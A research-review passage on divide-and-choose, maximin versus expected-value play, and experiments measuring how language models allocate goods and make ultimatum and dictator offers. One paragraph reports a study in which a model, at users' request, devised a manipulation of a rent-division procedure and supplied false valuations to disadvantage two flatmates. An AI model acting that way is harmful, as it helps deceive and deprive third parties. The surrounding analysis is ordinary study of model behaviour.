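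To stop the cutter altogether, the chooser needs a more systematic strategy. Brânzei and colleagues prove that one exists that holds her average to about one half, whatever she does. It also guarantees him an average of at least 1/2 − 1/√T after T rounds, which is 0.40 after 100 rounds and 0.49 after 10,000.

The chooser would have had at least half in every round if he had always taken his favourite piece, so defending himself makes his guarantee slightly worse. He has a reason to do it if he minds the divider getting more than he gets, or if he expects her to give up and offer him better cuts. A chooser who wants only to protect his own worst case takes his favourite piece every time, which lets a searching divider exploit him.

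More complicated cuts raise the potential gain but make learning harder. If the divider likes both ends of the cake and the chooser likes the centre, a single cut forces her to give up an end she wants, while two cuts let her hand over the centre and keep both ends. Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, show that with two or more cuts, her shortfall against the same simple chooser grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If she can divide the cake into any two sets, the worst-case shortfall grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the logarithm, which applies to a single cut, is about 14, while the square root is 1,000. An agent that learns quickly with a single cut may therefore learn very slowly when it has to sort hundreds of items into two piles.

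### The nearest evidence on LLM agents

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had an LLM agent play divider or chooser, whether with a cake, a plot of land or bundles of items. We therefore don't know whether these agents, as dividers, would take the sure half or gamble for more. Several related experiments offer indirect evidence.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates sharing ten items, with a stated value for each item. In some versions, the model saw every pirate's bundle and decided whether to keep its own or swap. The models accepted swaps that left both pirates better off far more often than people did, and almost never accepted swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off. An LLM chooser would probably also take the piece worth more to it, like the chooser in the binary-search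 example, but this is a guess because the games differ. A swap between visible bundles involves no risk, so it can't distinguish maximin from expected value, and none of the other pirates used the model's answers to plan the next division.

Two other studies let models claim shares of a good, but under rules where the claims don't show whether a model plays for the guaranteed minimum or the expected value. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two models each demand part of a dollar at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than a dollar. Any demand can end in zero, so all demands have the same guaranteed minimum and are equally good under maximin.

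*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a gentler rule. Two agents claim hats, books and balls, and if their claims to an item exceed the supply, they split it in proportion to those claims. Claiming all ten hats guarantees at least five and also gets the most hats whatever the other agent claims, so in a single round, an agent playing for the guaranteed minimum and one playing for the expected value would both claim everything.

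In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), three agents tried to divide five tasks among themselves and agreed in 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict message format and the need for all three to settle on an identical assignment were too much for a small model. This failure isn't evidence about whether agents are cautious, but it is a reason to keep the format of any divide-and-choose test simple.

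A language model seems able to work out a manipulation when a user asks for one. In *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 how three of five flatmates could game the rent-division procedure on the website Spliddit so that the other two would miss out on the best three rooms. The model explained the procedure and supplied false valuations for the three to report. An LLM divider that makes an equal cut may therefore be able to find a better one, though in this case the user supplied the goal and the model was an adviser with no share of its own at stake.

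An equal cut is hard to interpret mainly because of evidence from dictator games. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that LLM agents tended towards a 50/50 split, although some often gave most of the money away and Qwen kept more for itself. Nobody can refuse a dictator's split, so caution can't explain an even one. If the same habit carries over to divide-and-choose, it will produce what looks like the maximin cut. But generous behaviour can also have a cautious motive. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) conclude that ultimatum game offers which looked altruistic reflected the risk of rejection.

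### An experiment that would separate the player types

The safe cut must differ from the obvious one, so that an agent that halves the length out of habit is easy to recognise. For example, an agent might divide a 100-metre strip of land, valuing each of the first 75 metres at 0.8 points and each of the last 25 at 1.6, for a total of 100. The safe cut is at 62.5 metres, which leaves 50 points on each side. A cut at 50 metres divides the length equally but leaves only 40 points on the left.

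The prompt should state the odds. For each fence position, it can give the number of choosers out of 100 who would take the right-hand side. In the lopsided condition, 88 would do so with the fence at 70 metres and about 74 with the fence at 77, which matches the belief behind the earlier table. The rival players would then put the fence at these positions, in metres from the left end:

| What the prompt tells the divider | Maximin | Very cautious (ρ = 0.1) | Expected value | Halves the length |
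|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers' half-points spread evenly over all 100 points | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Half-points spread evenly over the right-hand 50 points | 62.5 | 70 | 77 | 50 |
| Half-points spread evenly over the left-hand 50 points | 62.5 | 55 | 47 | 50 |
| One known chooser, half-point at 87.5 metres, who always takes the side he prefers | 62.5 | just under 87.5 | just under 87.5 | 50 |

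The condition with symmetric odds tests whether the agent can find its own equal-value cut, and its prompt has to state those odds explicitly. Otherwise the agent may guess that the chooser values every metre equally, as the Essex participants may have done, which would put his half-point at 50 metres. An expected-value player would then build the fence just past 50 metres and expect to keep the right-hand side, worth about 60 points to her. An agent that merely halves the length would build it in almost exactly the same place.

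Moving the odds from one side to the other also helps distinguish expected-value play from a habit of cutting a bit further to the right, like the one Kyropoulou and colleagues describe. That habit would look like expected-value play when the half-points lie on the right, but it would shift the cut in the wrong direction when they lie on the left.

With the known chooser, the very cautious player moves the fence as far as the expected-value player does, because nothing is uncertain. A strict maximin player still puts it at 62.5 metres, since the rules allow the chooser to take either side. An agent that does the same is either ignoring the information about the chooser or doesn't believe it. A researcher can tell which by asking the agent, in separate runs, how many choosers out of 100 would take the right-hand side at various fence positions. Asking in the same run could prompt the agent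 to do a calculation it would otherwise have skipped. The researcher can also ask what the agent would get in each case from the fence it has just proposed, because an arithmetic error can look like a preference for risk.

The prompt should avoid the words "cake" and "divide-and-choose", which textbooks closely associate with equal cuts. Some runs should mirror the strip and swap the names of the two sides. If the agent picks from a list of positions, their order should vary. In the dictator task that Wang and colleagues used, the 21 options run from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. The even split is also the middle entry, so a bias toward the middle of the list would look like a preference for fairness.

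A further set of runs would replace the chooser with a random device that takes one side with the same stated odds, and nobody would receive that side. If the agent moves its fence only when another person gets the side it doesn't, its concern for that person was affecting the cut.

The habit of splitting evenly also shows up clearly with goods that are of little use in small amounts. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example in which two people share ten hours of an activity and one of them values x hours at x(x − 6). Five hours are worth −5 to him, no hours are worth 0 and all ten are worth 40. If he is the divider, his safest choice is to put all ten hours on one side, because he then can't do worse than 0. An agent that offers two halves of five hours is following a habit and is certain to get −5, even though an equal split is supposed to protect the divider.

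In the table's lopsided conditions, the best fence beats the safe one by only about six points on average, so an agent could overlook the difference. A bolder condition would offer two fences, the safe one and a risky one that puts 90 points on the left, and state that 95 out of 100 choosers take the right-hand side. The risky fence averages 86 points, while the safe one guarantees 50. Refusing the risky fence implies a ρ of at least 0.07. If an agent refuses it and also stays at 62.5 metres when small shifts are favourable, mild risk aversion can't explain its play.

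To study the chooser, the researcher could have a program cut a strip for the agent over 20 rounds, using binary search to find the point where the agent values both sides equally. An agent that always takes the more valuable side will soon be getting barely more than half. Taking the less valuable side in early rounds can mislead the program and may lead to better cuts for the agent later. In the last round it can only lower the agent's payoff, so an agent that does it then has misunderstood the game or is willing to accept less to keep the divider's share down.

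## When models judge or allocate: maximin as a standard of fairness

Most research on language models and fair division asks the model to divide goods among other people, or to judge a division that someone else made. The model gets none of the goods, so it has no worst case of its own to protect. "Maximin" in this research means Rawlsian maximin, which ranks allocations by how well the worst-off person does:

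$$\max_A \min_i v_i(A_i)$$

Here A is an allocation and v_i(A_i) is what person i thinks her own bundle is worth. A maximin player solves a problem of the same form, but she takes the minimum over her own possible outcomes, while an allocator takes it over people.

### Four standards, four allocations

Suppose the sister and brother also inherit a clock, a painting and a rug, and ask a model to divide them. The model can't split an item, but it may throw one away. The sister values the clock at 45 points, the painting at 20 and the rug at 35. Her brother values them at 35, 40 and 25. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) chose these numbers in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* so that four common standards lead to four different allocations.

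| Standard | Requirement | Sister gets | Brother gets | Value to her, to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's bundle | clock | painting | 45, 40 |
| Equitability | The gap between best-off and worst-off is as small as possible | rug | clock | 35, 35 |
| Rawlsian maximin | The worst-off person gets as much as possible | clock | painting, rug | 45, 65 |
| Total welfare | The sum of the values is as large as possible | clock, rug | painting | 80, 40 |

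Helping the worst-off can mean giving people unequal shares. The equal division gives each sibling 35, while the Rawlsian allocation gives each at least 45. The Rawlsian allocation still leaves the sister envious, because she values her own share at 45 and her brother's two items at 55. Every way of handing out all three items leaves someone envious, so an envy-free allocator has to leave at least one item unassigned. Researchers therefore also check for Pareto optimality, which means that nobody could get more without someone else getting less.

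### Asking for the fairest division

Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024 on ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study. Each problem had two or three recipients and three to six goods, and three problems also included a little money. Hosseini and Khanna listed everyone's valuations in the prompt, asked for the fairest allocation and said that there were no correct answers. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The table gives the share of answers that met each standard, and one answer can meet several.

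| | Envy-free | Equitable | Rawlsian maximin | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43.8% | 30.7% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 8.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.8% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.6% | 7.9% | 14.4% | 16.8% |

The models proposed equitable allocations about a quarter as often as people did. GPT-4o proposed Rawlsian allocations about as often as people did, but this doesn't show that it prioritized the worst-off, because many of these allocations were also envy-free or had the highest total.

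In one problem, these standards favor different allocations. The worst-off of three people can get at most 45, and about 39% of human respondents proposed one of the two allocations that achieve this. GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed an envy-free allocation worth 47, 48 and 43 to the three people. Llama and Gemini most often proposed an allocation with the highest total, worth 47, 93 and 20. The envy-free allocation gives the worst-off person only two points less than the maximin allocations do, so Hosseini and Khanna also tested a version with larger gaps. In that version the worst-off person could have had 50, but in 86 of 100 runs Claude proposed an envy-free allocation that left one person with 35.

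These models didn't generally favor the worst-off, though they may have failed to find the allocation that would. Their explanations describe handing out goods one at a time to people who value them highly. This method often produces a high total value or an envy-free allocation, but rarely an equal one.

Hosseini and Khanna then let the models choose from a menu of four or five complete allocations, so they no longer had to search for one themselves. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal allocation in more than 60% of runs on each of five problems, and Claude chose it in more than 70% on four of the five. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2% of the time.

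The menu results show that GPT-4o and Claude favor equality, but they are evidence against Rawlsian maximin. In one problem, the equal allocation gave three people 45 each, while another option gave them 48, 60 and 52. Both models chose the equal allocation more than 80% of the time, even though everyone, including the worst-off, would have received more under the other option. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* reports an experiment that tried to separate concern for equality from concern for the worst-off in people who divided resources among others. The size of the smallest share explained their choices better than the spread of the shares.

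A persona that cared about the worst-off helped only a little. With it, Claude found the Rawlsian allocation of the three inherited items in 59% of runs, GPT-4o in 41%, Gemini in 15% and Llama in 6%. A direct instruction to maximize the smallest value raised these figures to 87%, 71%, 40% and 31%. With a persona that cared about the total, all four models maximized the total in at least 96% of runs, since they only had to give each item to whoever valued it most. A failure to help the worst-off is therefore weak evidence of what a model favors, at least for models that struggle with the arithmetic.

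### Comparing models with an algorithm

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, used much larger problems, typically with five people and 15 goods. They asked three of the same models to allocate goods "fairly", without defining the word, and compared the results with an algorithm, used by the website Spliddit, that maximises the product of everyone's values. The algorithm isn't Rawlsian, because for the three inherited items it picks the 80–40 split (product 3,200) over the 45–65 split (product 2,925).

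Cookson and colleagues scored each allocation by how close it came to several standards. *Envy-freeness up to one good* allows envy only if removing one item from the other person's bundle would end it. A person's *maximin share* is the most she could guarantee herself if she sorted the goods into as many bundles as there are people and received the one she values least. This standard is based on the divider's security level in divide-and-choose. The sister's maximin share is 45, because her best sorting puts the clock in one bundle and the remaining two items in the other.

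| Average score | Envy-free up to one good | Maximin share | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 33% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 35% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 18% | 94% |
| Algorithm | 100% | 99% | 86% |

An allocation with a maximin-share score of 33% gives at least one person only a third of what she could have guaranteed herself. The models gave up a lot of fairness for six to eight extra points of total welfare.

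The gap partly reflects how Cookson and colleagues generated the problems. Some recipients valued nearly everything more highly than others did, so high total welfare required giving them most of the goods. As these differences grew, the models' envy scores fell quickly while total welfare stayed high. The models were fairer on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, where every participant spreads the same 1,000 points. *Don't Try This at Home* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah), an earlier version of the study, reports that those problems were also small, and about 95% of them involved two or three people.

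The answer format may have mattered too. The models had to list who got each good, without giving any reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna found that asking for such a list straight away pushed several models towards giving each good to whoever valued it most.

But inability isn't the whole explanation. When Cookson and colleagues stated the envy condition as a combinatorial puzzle, with no mention of fairness or goods, the envy scores of GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell as recipients' values diverged, though Claude still put the total first.

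Newer models also allocate unequally. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to twelve smaller models over roughly 100 rounds, counting each task as a benefit to the recipient. They conclude that most of the allocators are strongly utilitarian, putting total output ahead of equality. All 20 spread the tasks less evenly than random assignment would have, but none scored above 70 for efficiency, while a simple rule that favored the best performers scored 122. The allocators accepted a lot of inequality for only part of the output available, so calling them "utilitarian" seems too generous. The study also measures fairness by how evenly tasks are spread, which doesn't show how much weight a model gives to the worst-off.

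### Giving the model a share

Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients. In one problem with three recipients, Claude as a bystander most often gave one of them goods worth 60 to that person. When Claude took that person's place, in 88 of 100 runs it kept a good worth 40 and discarded one it valued at 20. The other two valued the discarded good at only 1 and 4, and neither received it, so Claude made itself the worst-off of the three without helping anyone. In the same position, GPT-4o most often left itself with 20 instead of 60, though in a different problem its share rose from 43 to 52 when it became a recipient. People gave much the same answers as bystanders and as recipients.

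The new prompt also included the condition that the model's proposal would take effect only if everyone agreed. The modest claims, which look like self-sacrifice, could therefore come from concern for the others, an attempt to avoid rejection, or confusion about the discarded good.

Han and colleagues, who used the pirate scenario, paired each of 150 people with a model run that answered the same ten questions, some of which asked whether the pirate's own share was acceptable. When everyone's bundles were visible, people accepted 86% of the shares that reached or came close to a quarter of the total value, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 19%. Most models nearly always accepted envy-free allocations but were much stricter than people about weaker guarantees. The stronger reasoning models were no closer to human judgments than the small ones. GPT-5.6-Terra matched the paired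 person's answer 61% of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4 did so 67% of the time.

The prompt doesn't specify what happens after a model rejects a share, and a maximin player's choice would depend on that. If refusing means sorting the items into four bundles and taking the last one left, she can guarantee herself no more than her maximin share, so she accepts anything worth at least that much. If refusing has no downside, she can safely reject any share. The answers therefore measure a standard of fairness rather than an attitude to risk, even when a model rejects most shares and seems to be holding out for more.

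That standard also changed with the question. Han and colleagues used another model to label the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often compared it with a quarter of the total or with the other bundles. When they were asked whether to swap, and the allocation wasn't envy-free, 65–97% of the reasoning was about the model's own payoff. If the criterion changes this much between two questions about a bundle, it may well change between dividing goods for strangers and bargaining for oneself.

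### From allocator to party

Suppose that a model does consistently favor the worst-off as an allocator. It's tempting to conclude that it would also play safe as a party. Consider two choices:

- As an allocator, it can give two strangers 50 points each, or give one of them 100 and the other 20.
- As a party, it faces the earlier choice between a sure 50 and a 90% chance of 100, with 20 otherwise.

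An agent can consistently follow a Rawlsian rule for strangers, giving each 50, and then take the gamble itself because it maximizes expected value. It could also choose the 100–20 split for the strangers because the total is higher, but never risk its own 50. The allocator faces no uncertainty and the gambler affects nobody else, so a rule for one choice doesn't settle the other.

Rawls's argument does connect the two. He imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. The share of a group that gets each outcome then becomes a person's chance of getting it, as *Biases in choices about fairness psychology and economic inequality* (2015) explains. Behind the veil, the 100–20 split is a coin flip with an average of 60. A maximin player prefers 50 for everyone, while an expected-value player prefers the coin flip.

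Even here, an agent can choose 50 for everyone without following maximin. A ρ of about 0.013 on the earlier risk-aversion scale is enough, far less than it takes to refuse the 90% gamble. The argument also applies only to an agent that decides for others by imagining itself in a random person's place.

Some people may apply the same standard when dividing money among others as when taking risks themselves. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment in which Kameda and colleagues had participants distribute money among three others and choose lotteries for themselves. Those who favored the worst-off often chose the lottery with the best worst case, while those who favored the largest total preferred riskier lotteries with higher returns. Kameda and colleagues suggest that taking another person's perspective links the two kinds of decision. We can't assume that this correlation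 among people also holds among models.

The limited evidence on models offers little support for the inference. Wang and colleagues found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave away more than people did in the dictator game. In a separate risk task, GPT was more risk averse than people, but DeepSeek and Qwen were less so. Generosity therefore didn't consistently come with caution, but the study compared only a few models, and a dictator gives away her own money while an outside allocator doesn't.

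*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks to estimate models' concern for their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. These estimates didn't consistently predict how the models played three games that set private gain against the common good, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. Watching a model play a related game therefore seems a better way to predict its play than asking it about fair divisions.

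A direct test would give the same models three tasks with the same numbers: divide points among strangers, choose a gamble for themselves, and choose a division before learning which share they will get. The allocation task should include a choice such as 45 points each or a split of 48, 60 and 52, to distinguish a preference for equality from concern for the worst-off. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) already tests risk preferences in 54 models from six companies, using surveys, lotteries and written dilemmas, and researchers could give the same models the allocation tasks.

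A correlation across those models could still arise because models from the same company share training data and methods. A better experiment would fine-tune one model to favor the worst-off when it divides goods for others, using examples that never mention risk. The experimenters would then offer it gambles and let it play as the divider. If it started refusing the 90% gamble and cutting for the guaranteed half, that would be good evidence of a link. If only its allocations for others changed, a designer would have to measure its play directly.

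## Offers in the ultimatum game: paying to avoid rejection

A proposer in the ultimatum game risks rejection with every offer. A larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the proposer a smaller share.

Suppose the pie is $100 and the proposer believes the following.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Average payoff | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.50 | $80 | $40.00 | 4.47 |
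| $30 | 0.90 | $70 | $63.00 | 7.53 |
| $40 | 0.97 | $60 | $58.20 | 7.51 |
| $50 | 1 | $50 | $50.00 | 7.07 |

An expected-value player offers $30 and a maximin player offers $50. A player who maximises the expected square root is almost indifferent between $30 and $40. On the earlier ρ scale, a player offers $40 once ρ passes 0.02 and $50 once it passes about 0.053. Someone with a ρ of 0.053 would take a sure $13 in place of a coin flip between $100 and nothing. A player with these beliefs must therefore be very cautious to offer half, but need not follow strict maximin. A player who is more pessimistic about low offers being accepted can offer half without any caution, as Manski's proposers showed.

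The maximin prediction depends on the certainty in the last row. Strictly speaking, every offer has a security level of zero, so maximin makes no prediction unless we assume the proposer regards some offers as safe. Below, we count an offer as fitting maximin if it is the smallest one the proposer could reasonably regard as safe, which is usually about half when the responder is a person.

Offers above half are harder to justify. A proposer who offers $68 keeps $32, so even if acceptance is certain, this beats an equal split on average only if the responder would refuse the equal split more than 36% of the time. For an offer of $90, that threshold rises to 80%. No belief about the responder justifies offering all $100, because the proposer gets nothing whether the responder accepts or refuses.

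Tisserand, in *Ultimatum game*, combined 97 results from 42 articles published between 1983 and 2012 and found that people's weighted average offer was 42.3% of the total.

### Six models and four stakes

Araujo and Uhlig had six models split $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the prompt described the responder as a person or another AI. They planned at least 50 runs for each of the 16 combinations, each run in a fresh context. The prompts were a few plain sentences with no persona. Five of the models were small enough to run on a consumer notebook, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

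The three middle columns of the table come from a single regression and give changes in the offer in percentage points. The last column comes from separate runs in which the model named the smallest share a responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer | Stake ten times larger | Responder is a person, not an AI | Model advises a person instead of playing for itself | Average minimum it would accept |
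|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.1 | +6.8 | −10.2 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | −1.1 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −4.8 | +27.2 | −12.8 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | −1.8 | −71.6 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | +0.9 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | +12.9 | −5.3 | 36.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B's average offer is the closest to the human average, but only coincidentally, because it combines two very different behaviors. The model offered nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering roughly 20% when it advised a person. The sum to divide and the responder's options are the same in both cases, so either a maximin player or an expected-value player would make the same offer both times, unless it thought responders treat machines very differently.

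Four of the six models offered smaller shares of larger pies. Greater caution can't explain this. With the acceptance chances in the opening table, a player with a ρ of 0.01 per dollar offers $30 out of $100 but $500 out of $1,000, because more is at risk. The square-root player's share doesn't depend on the stake. The models' shares may fall because they expect responders to be less choosy about large sums, or because large sums push the models towards the textbook answer.

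DeepSeek's offers look the most like a response to beliefs about the other side. When it played for itself, it offered people about half at every stake, while its offers to other AIs fell from 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. A proposer who expects people to reject unfair offers and machines to accept low ones would make similar offers. Gemma, by contrast, offered people much less than it offered machines, which is hard to reconcile with decades of evidence that people reject low offers.

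The stated minimums varied just as widely. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, while Mistral's minimum was close to half but varied a lot between runs. The small Llama model's minimum was at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI. On average, all six models offered more than their own stated minimums. DeepSeek offered another AI 54% of $10, but its own minimum was about 19%. A proposer that maximized expected value and believed it faced a copy of itself would offer only the copy's minimum, although the prompt doesn't identify the other AI as a copy.

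### What the models wrote about their offers

The written rationales are mostly about avoiding rejection. Without information about the responder's preferences, the models tended to recommend giving more, and their rationales often cited fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. This is why Araujo and Uhlig now attribute the altruistic-looking offers to the risk of rejection. An earlier version of their paper put more weight on training that rewards politeness.

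The rationales support the newer reading, but fear of rejection doesn't justify offers this large. In one run, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give another AI $9 to maximise the likelihood of getting something. On average, that beats an equal split only if the other AI would reject an equal split more than 80% of the time, and Mistral's own stated minimum was below half. Its rationale describes a third objective, maximising the chance of acceptance with little regard for what is left, which would mean keeping only one cent if pursued consistently.

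GPT-5 mini, by contrast, wrote that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, so offering 1% is best. Under that assumption, the offer carries no risk of rejection, so it doesn't reveal the model's attitude to risk.

The rationales also contain errors in game theory. In some, the model calls the game zero-sum, and in others it appeals to tit-for-tat, although the game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also count it as a mistake when a model calls an altruistic split a Nash equilibrium. That seems harsh, since any split can be an equilibrium in this game. They sensibly warn that a rationale doesn't show that the model arrived at its offer through coherent calculation.

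Some models may also have misread the answer format. The prompt describes the whole sum as money "to distribute", and the answer template then asks for an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. A model that took the second field to mean the whole sum would enter $0 and $10, which add up correctly and so pass the consistency check. Mistral's rationale rules out this misreading in that run, but it could explain Llama 3.3 70B's offers of nearly 100%. Renaming the two fields would test this.

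### What a 96% loss means

Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much money each proposer gave up. Let U be the pie, t the responder's acceptance threshold and π the proposer's payoff, which is whatever it keeps if the offer is at least t and zero otherwise. The best possible payoff is U − t, so the forgone share is

$$\frac{(U-t)-\pi}{U-t}$$

For human responders, t is set at 25% of the pie. For AI responders, it is the model's own average stated minimum at the same stake and with the same kinds of player.

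If the pie is $100 and the responder accepts any offer of at least $25, the proposer can keep at most $75. The proposer loses none of that by offering $25, 33% by offering an equal split, 93% by offering $95, and 100% by offering $24, which the responder rejects. A loss near 100% can therefore mean that the proposer gave away almost everything or offered slightly too little, and the results include both cases.

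| Who made the offer, and to whom | Forgone payoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B for itself, to an AI | 96% | Gave away nearly everything |
| GPT-5 mini advising a person, to a person | 92% | Offered far less than 25% |
| DeepSeek advising a person, to an AI | 100% | Offered about 10%, below its own minimum |
| DeepSeek advising a person, to a person | 31% | Offered about half |
| GPT-5 mini for itself, to an AI | 8% | Offered little, and would itself accept almost nothing |

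GPT-5 mini's score also shows how sensitive the measure is to tiny amounts. When the model advised a person who faced another AI, it offered less than 2% on average and lost 96%, although the minimum it would accept in that situation was only about 1% or less. An accepted offer that small would lose almost nothing, so nearly all the runs must have offered just under that minimum. Because the minimum is an average, a few demanding runs could have raised it above what most runs would have accepted.

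Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly do not maximise expected payoff. That conclusion is too strong for the moderate losses, because the formula assumes that the proposer knows the threshold exactly. With the acceptance chances in the opening table, an offer of $30 earns the most on average, but the formula scores it as a 7% loss. An offer of $20 still earns $40 on average, but is scored as a total loss. A proposer who doesn't know the threshold could easily lose a third by this measure while trying to earn as much as possible. The conclusion holds for Llama 3.3 70B's giveaways, and for low offers to people if we accept 25% as a realistic threshold.

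### Taking away the right to refuse

The dictator game serves as a control because the recipient cannot refuse the offer. A self-interested player would keep everything, so comparing a model's offers in the two games shows how much of its ultimatum offer could be an attempt to avoid rejection.

*Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games to test the "fairness hypothesis", which goes back to Forsythe and colleagues in 1994. If fairness alone drove offers, they would be about the same in both games. People give about 28% on average as dictators, according to the figure that *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison. Tisserand's average for ultimatum offers is 42.3%, which suggests that people offer about 14 percentage points to avoid rejection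 and would give the rest anyway, though the two averages come from different samples.

Some models give about half even in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 of $100 in all 100 dictator runs. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4% on average under a neutral prompt. If either model offers half in the ultimatum game, the offer need not be an attempt to avoid rejection.

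Zhang and colleagues looked for what produces this giving inside the model. They ran pairs of dictator prompts that differed in one word, which made the decision-maker either generous or selfish, and recorded the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into simpler components called features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts. They then combined a subset of these differences into a single direction and added it to the model's activity while it answered a neutral prompt. Steering the model towards generosity moved its gifts towards an equal split, and steering it towards selfishness moved them towards zero.

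The same direction shifted the model's offers in the ultimatum game. The direction was derived entirely from a game without rejection, so at least part of an ultimatum offer comes from whatever produces giving in general. The model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed under the same treatment, which rules out a general push towards bigger numbers.

The "generous" direction may not represent generosity. Pushing the model in that direction also raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder, whereas a generous responder would surely accept less. Either a preference for equal splits or a habit of answering "half" could explain both changes. The fairness features tend to promote words like "split" and "equal", which fits either explanation.

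### Ten models in both games

Comparing the games works best when the same models play both under similar instructions. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, did this with ten models. They copied the design of a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India, where stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. In half of the runs they told the model that it already owned 493 rupees, and in the rest that it owned nothing. They ran each combination of game, wealth and stake 150 times.

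The instructions strongly encourage low offers. They explain that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero, so the proposer earns most by offering the minimum. The dictator version also recommends the minimum. With the original wording, the people in India offered only 19% on average, so the right human benchmark here is 19%, not 42%. Confusingly, the prompts also tell the model to respond as if it were human.

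The table averages over the five stakes, counting each equally. It uses the model names in the paper's list of identifiers, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the paper's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer as ultimatum proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
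| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

The bottom five models gave less when the other player could refuse. None of the player types in this report would have a reason to do this. A player who gives 49% out of fairness still has that motive in the ultimatum game, and the risk of refusal is a further reason to give more. Polachek and colleagues infer that these models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. The ultimatum prompt's longer argument for the minimum may instead have lowered their offers.

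For the top five, the increase from the first column to the second roughly measures how much more the model offers to avoid rejection. Claude Opus 4.5 kept nearly everything as a dictator but offered about a fifth of the pie when the responder could refuse. A self-interested player who expects responders to reject some small offers would do the same, while a maximin player would offer half, the safe amount. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in either game. Its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, which is what an expected-value player should offer if she believes the instructions.

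DeepSeek-R1 didn't always reason as if its instructions were true. Polachek and colleagues print two of its chains of thought for a 20-rupee pie, and both end with an offer of 5. In one, the model cites experiments in which people often reject offers below 20% and chooses a cautious offer. In the other, it goes back and forth between offers of 1, 5, 8 and 10, and between following the instructions and acting like a person. These two runs aren't typical, since the average offer for that pie was a little over 1 rupee, but they show that the model's reasoning departed from the instructions over how the responder would behave, rather than over how careful to be when the odds are known.

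The models' offers also varied erratically with the size of the pie, which the averages don't show. In the Indian experiment, people's offers fell steadily from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell at every step, and they started at 6%. Claude Opus 4.5 offered 37% of 200 rupees but 8% of 2,000. In the dictator game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees in every run, but exactly a fifth of 2,000. Neither caution nor greed explains a sudden change at one particular amount, so a model's offer at one stake is a poor guide to its offer at another.

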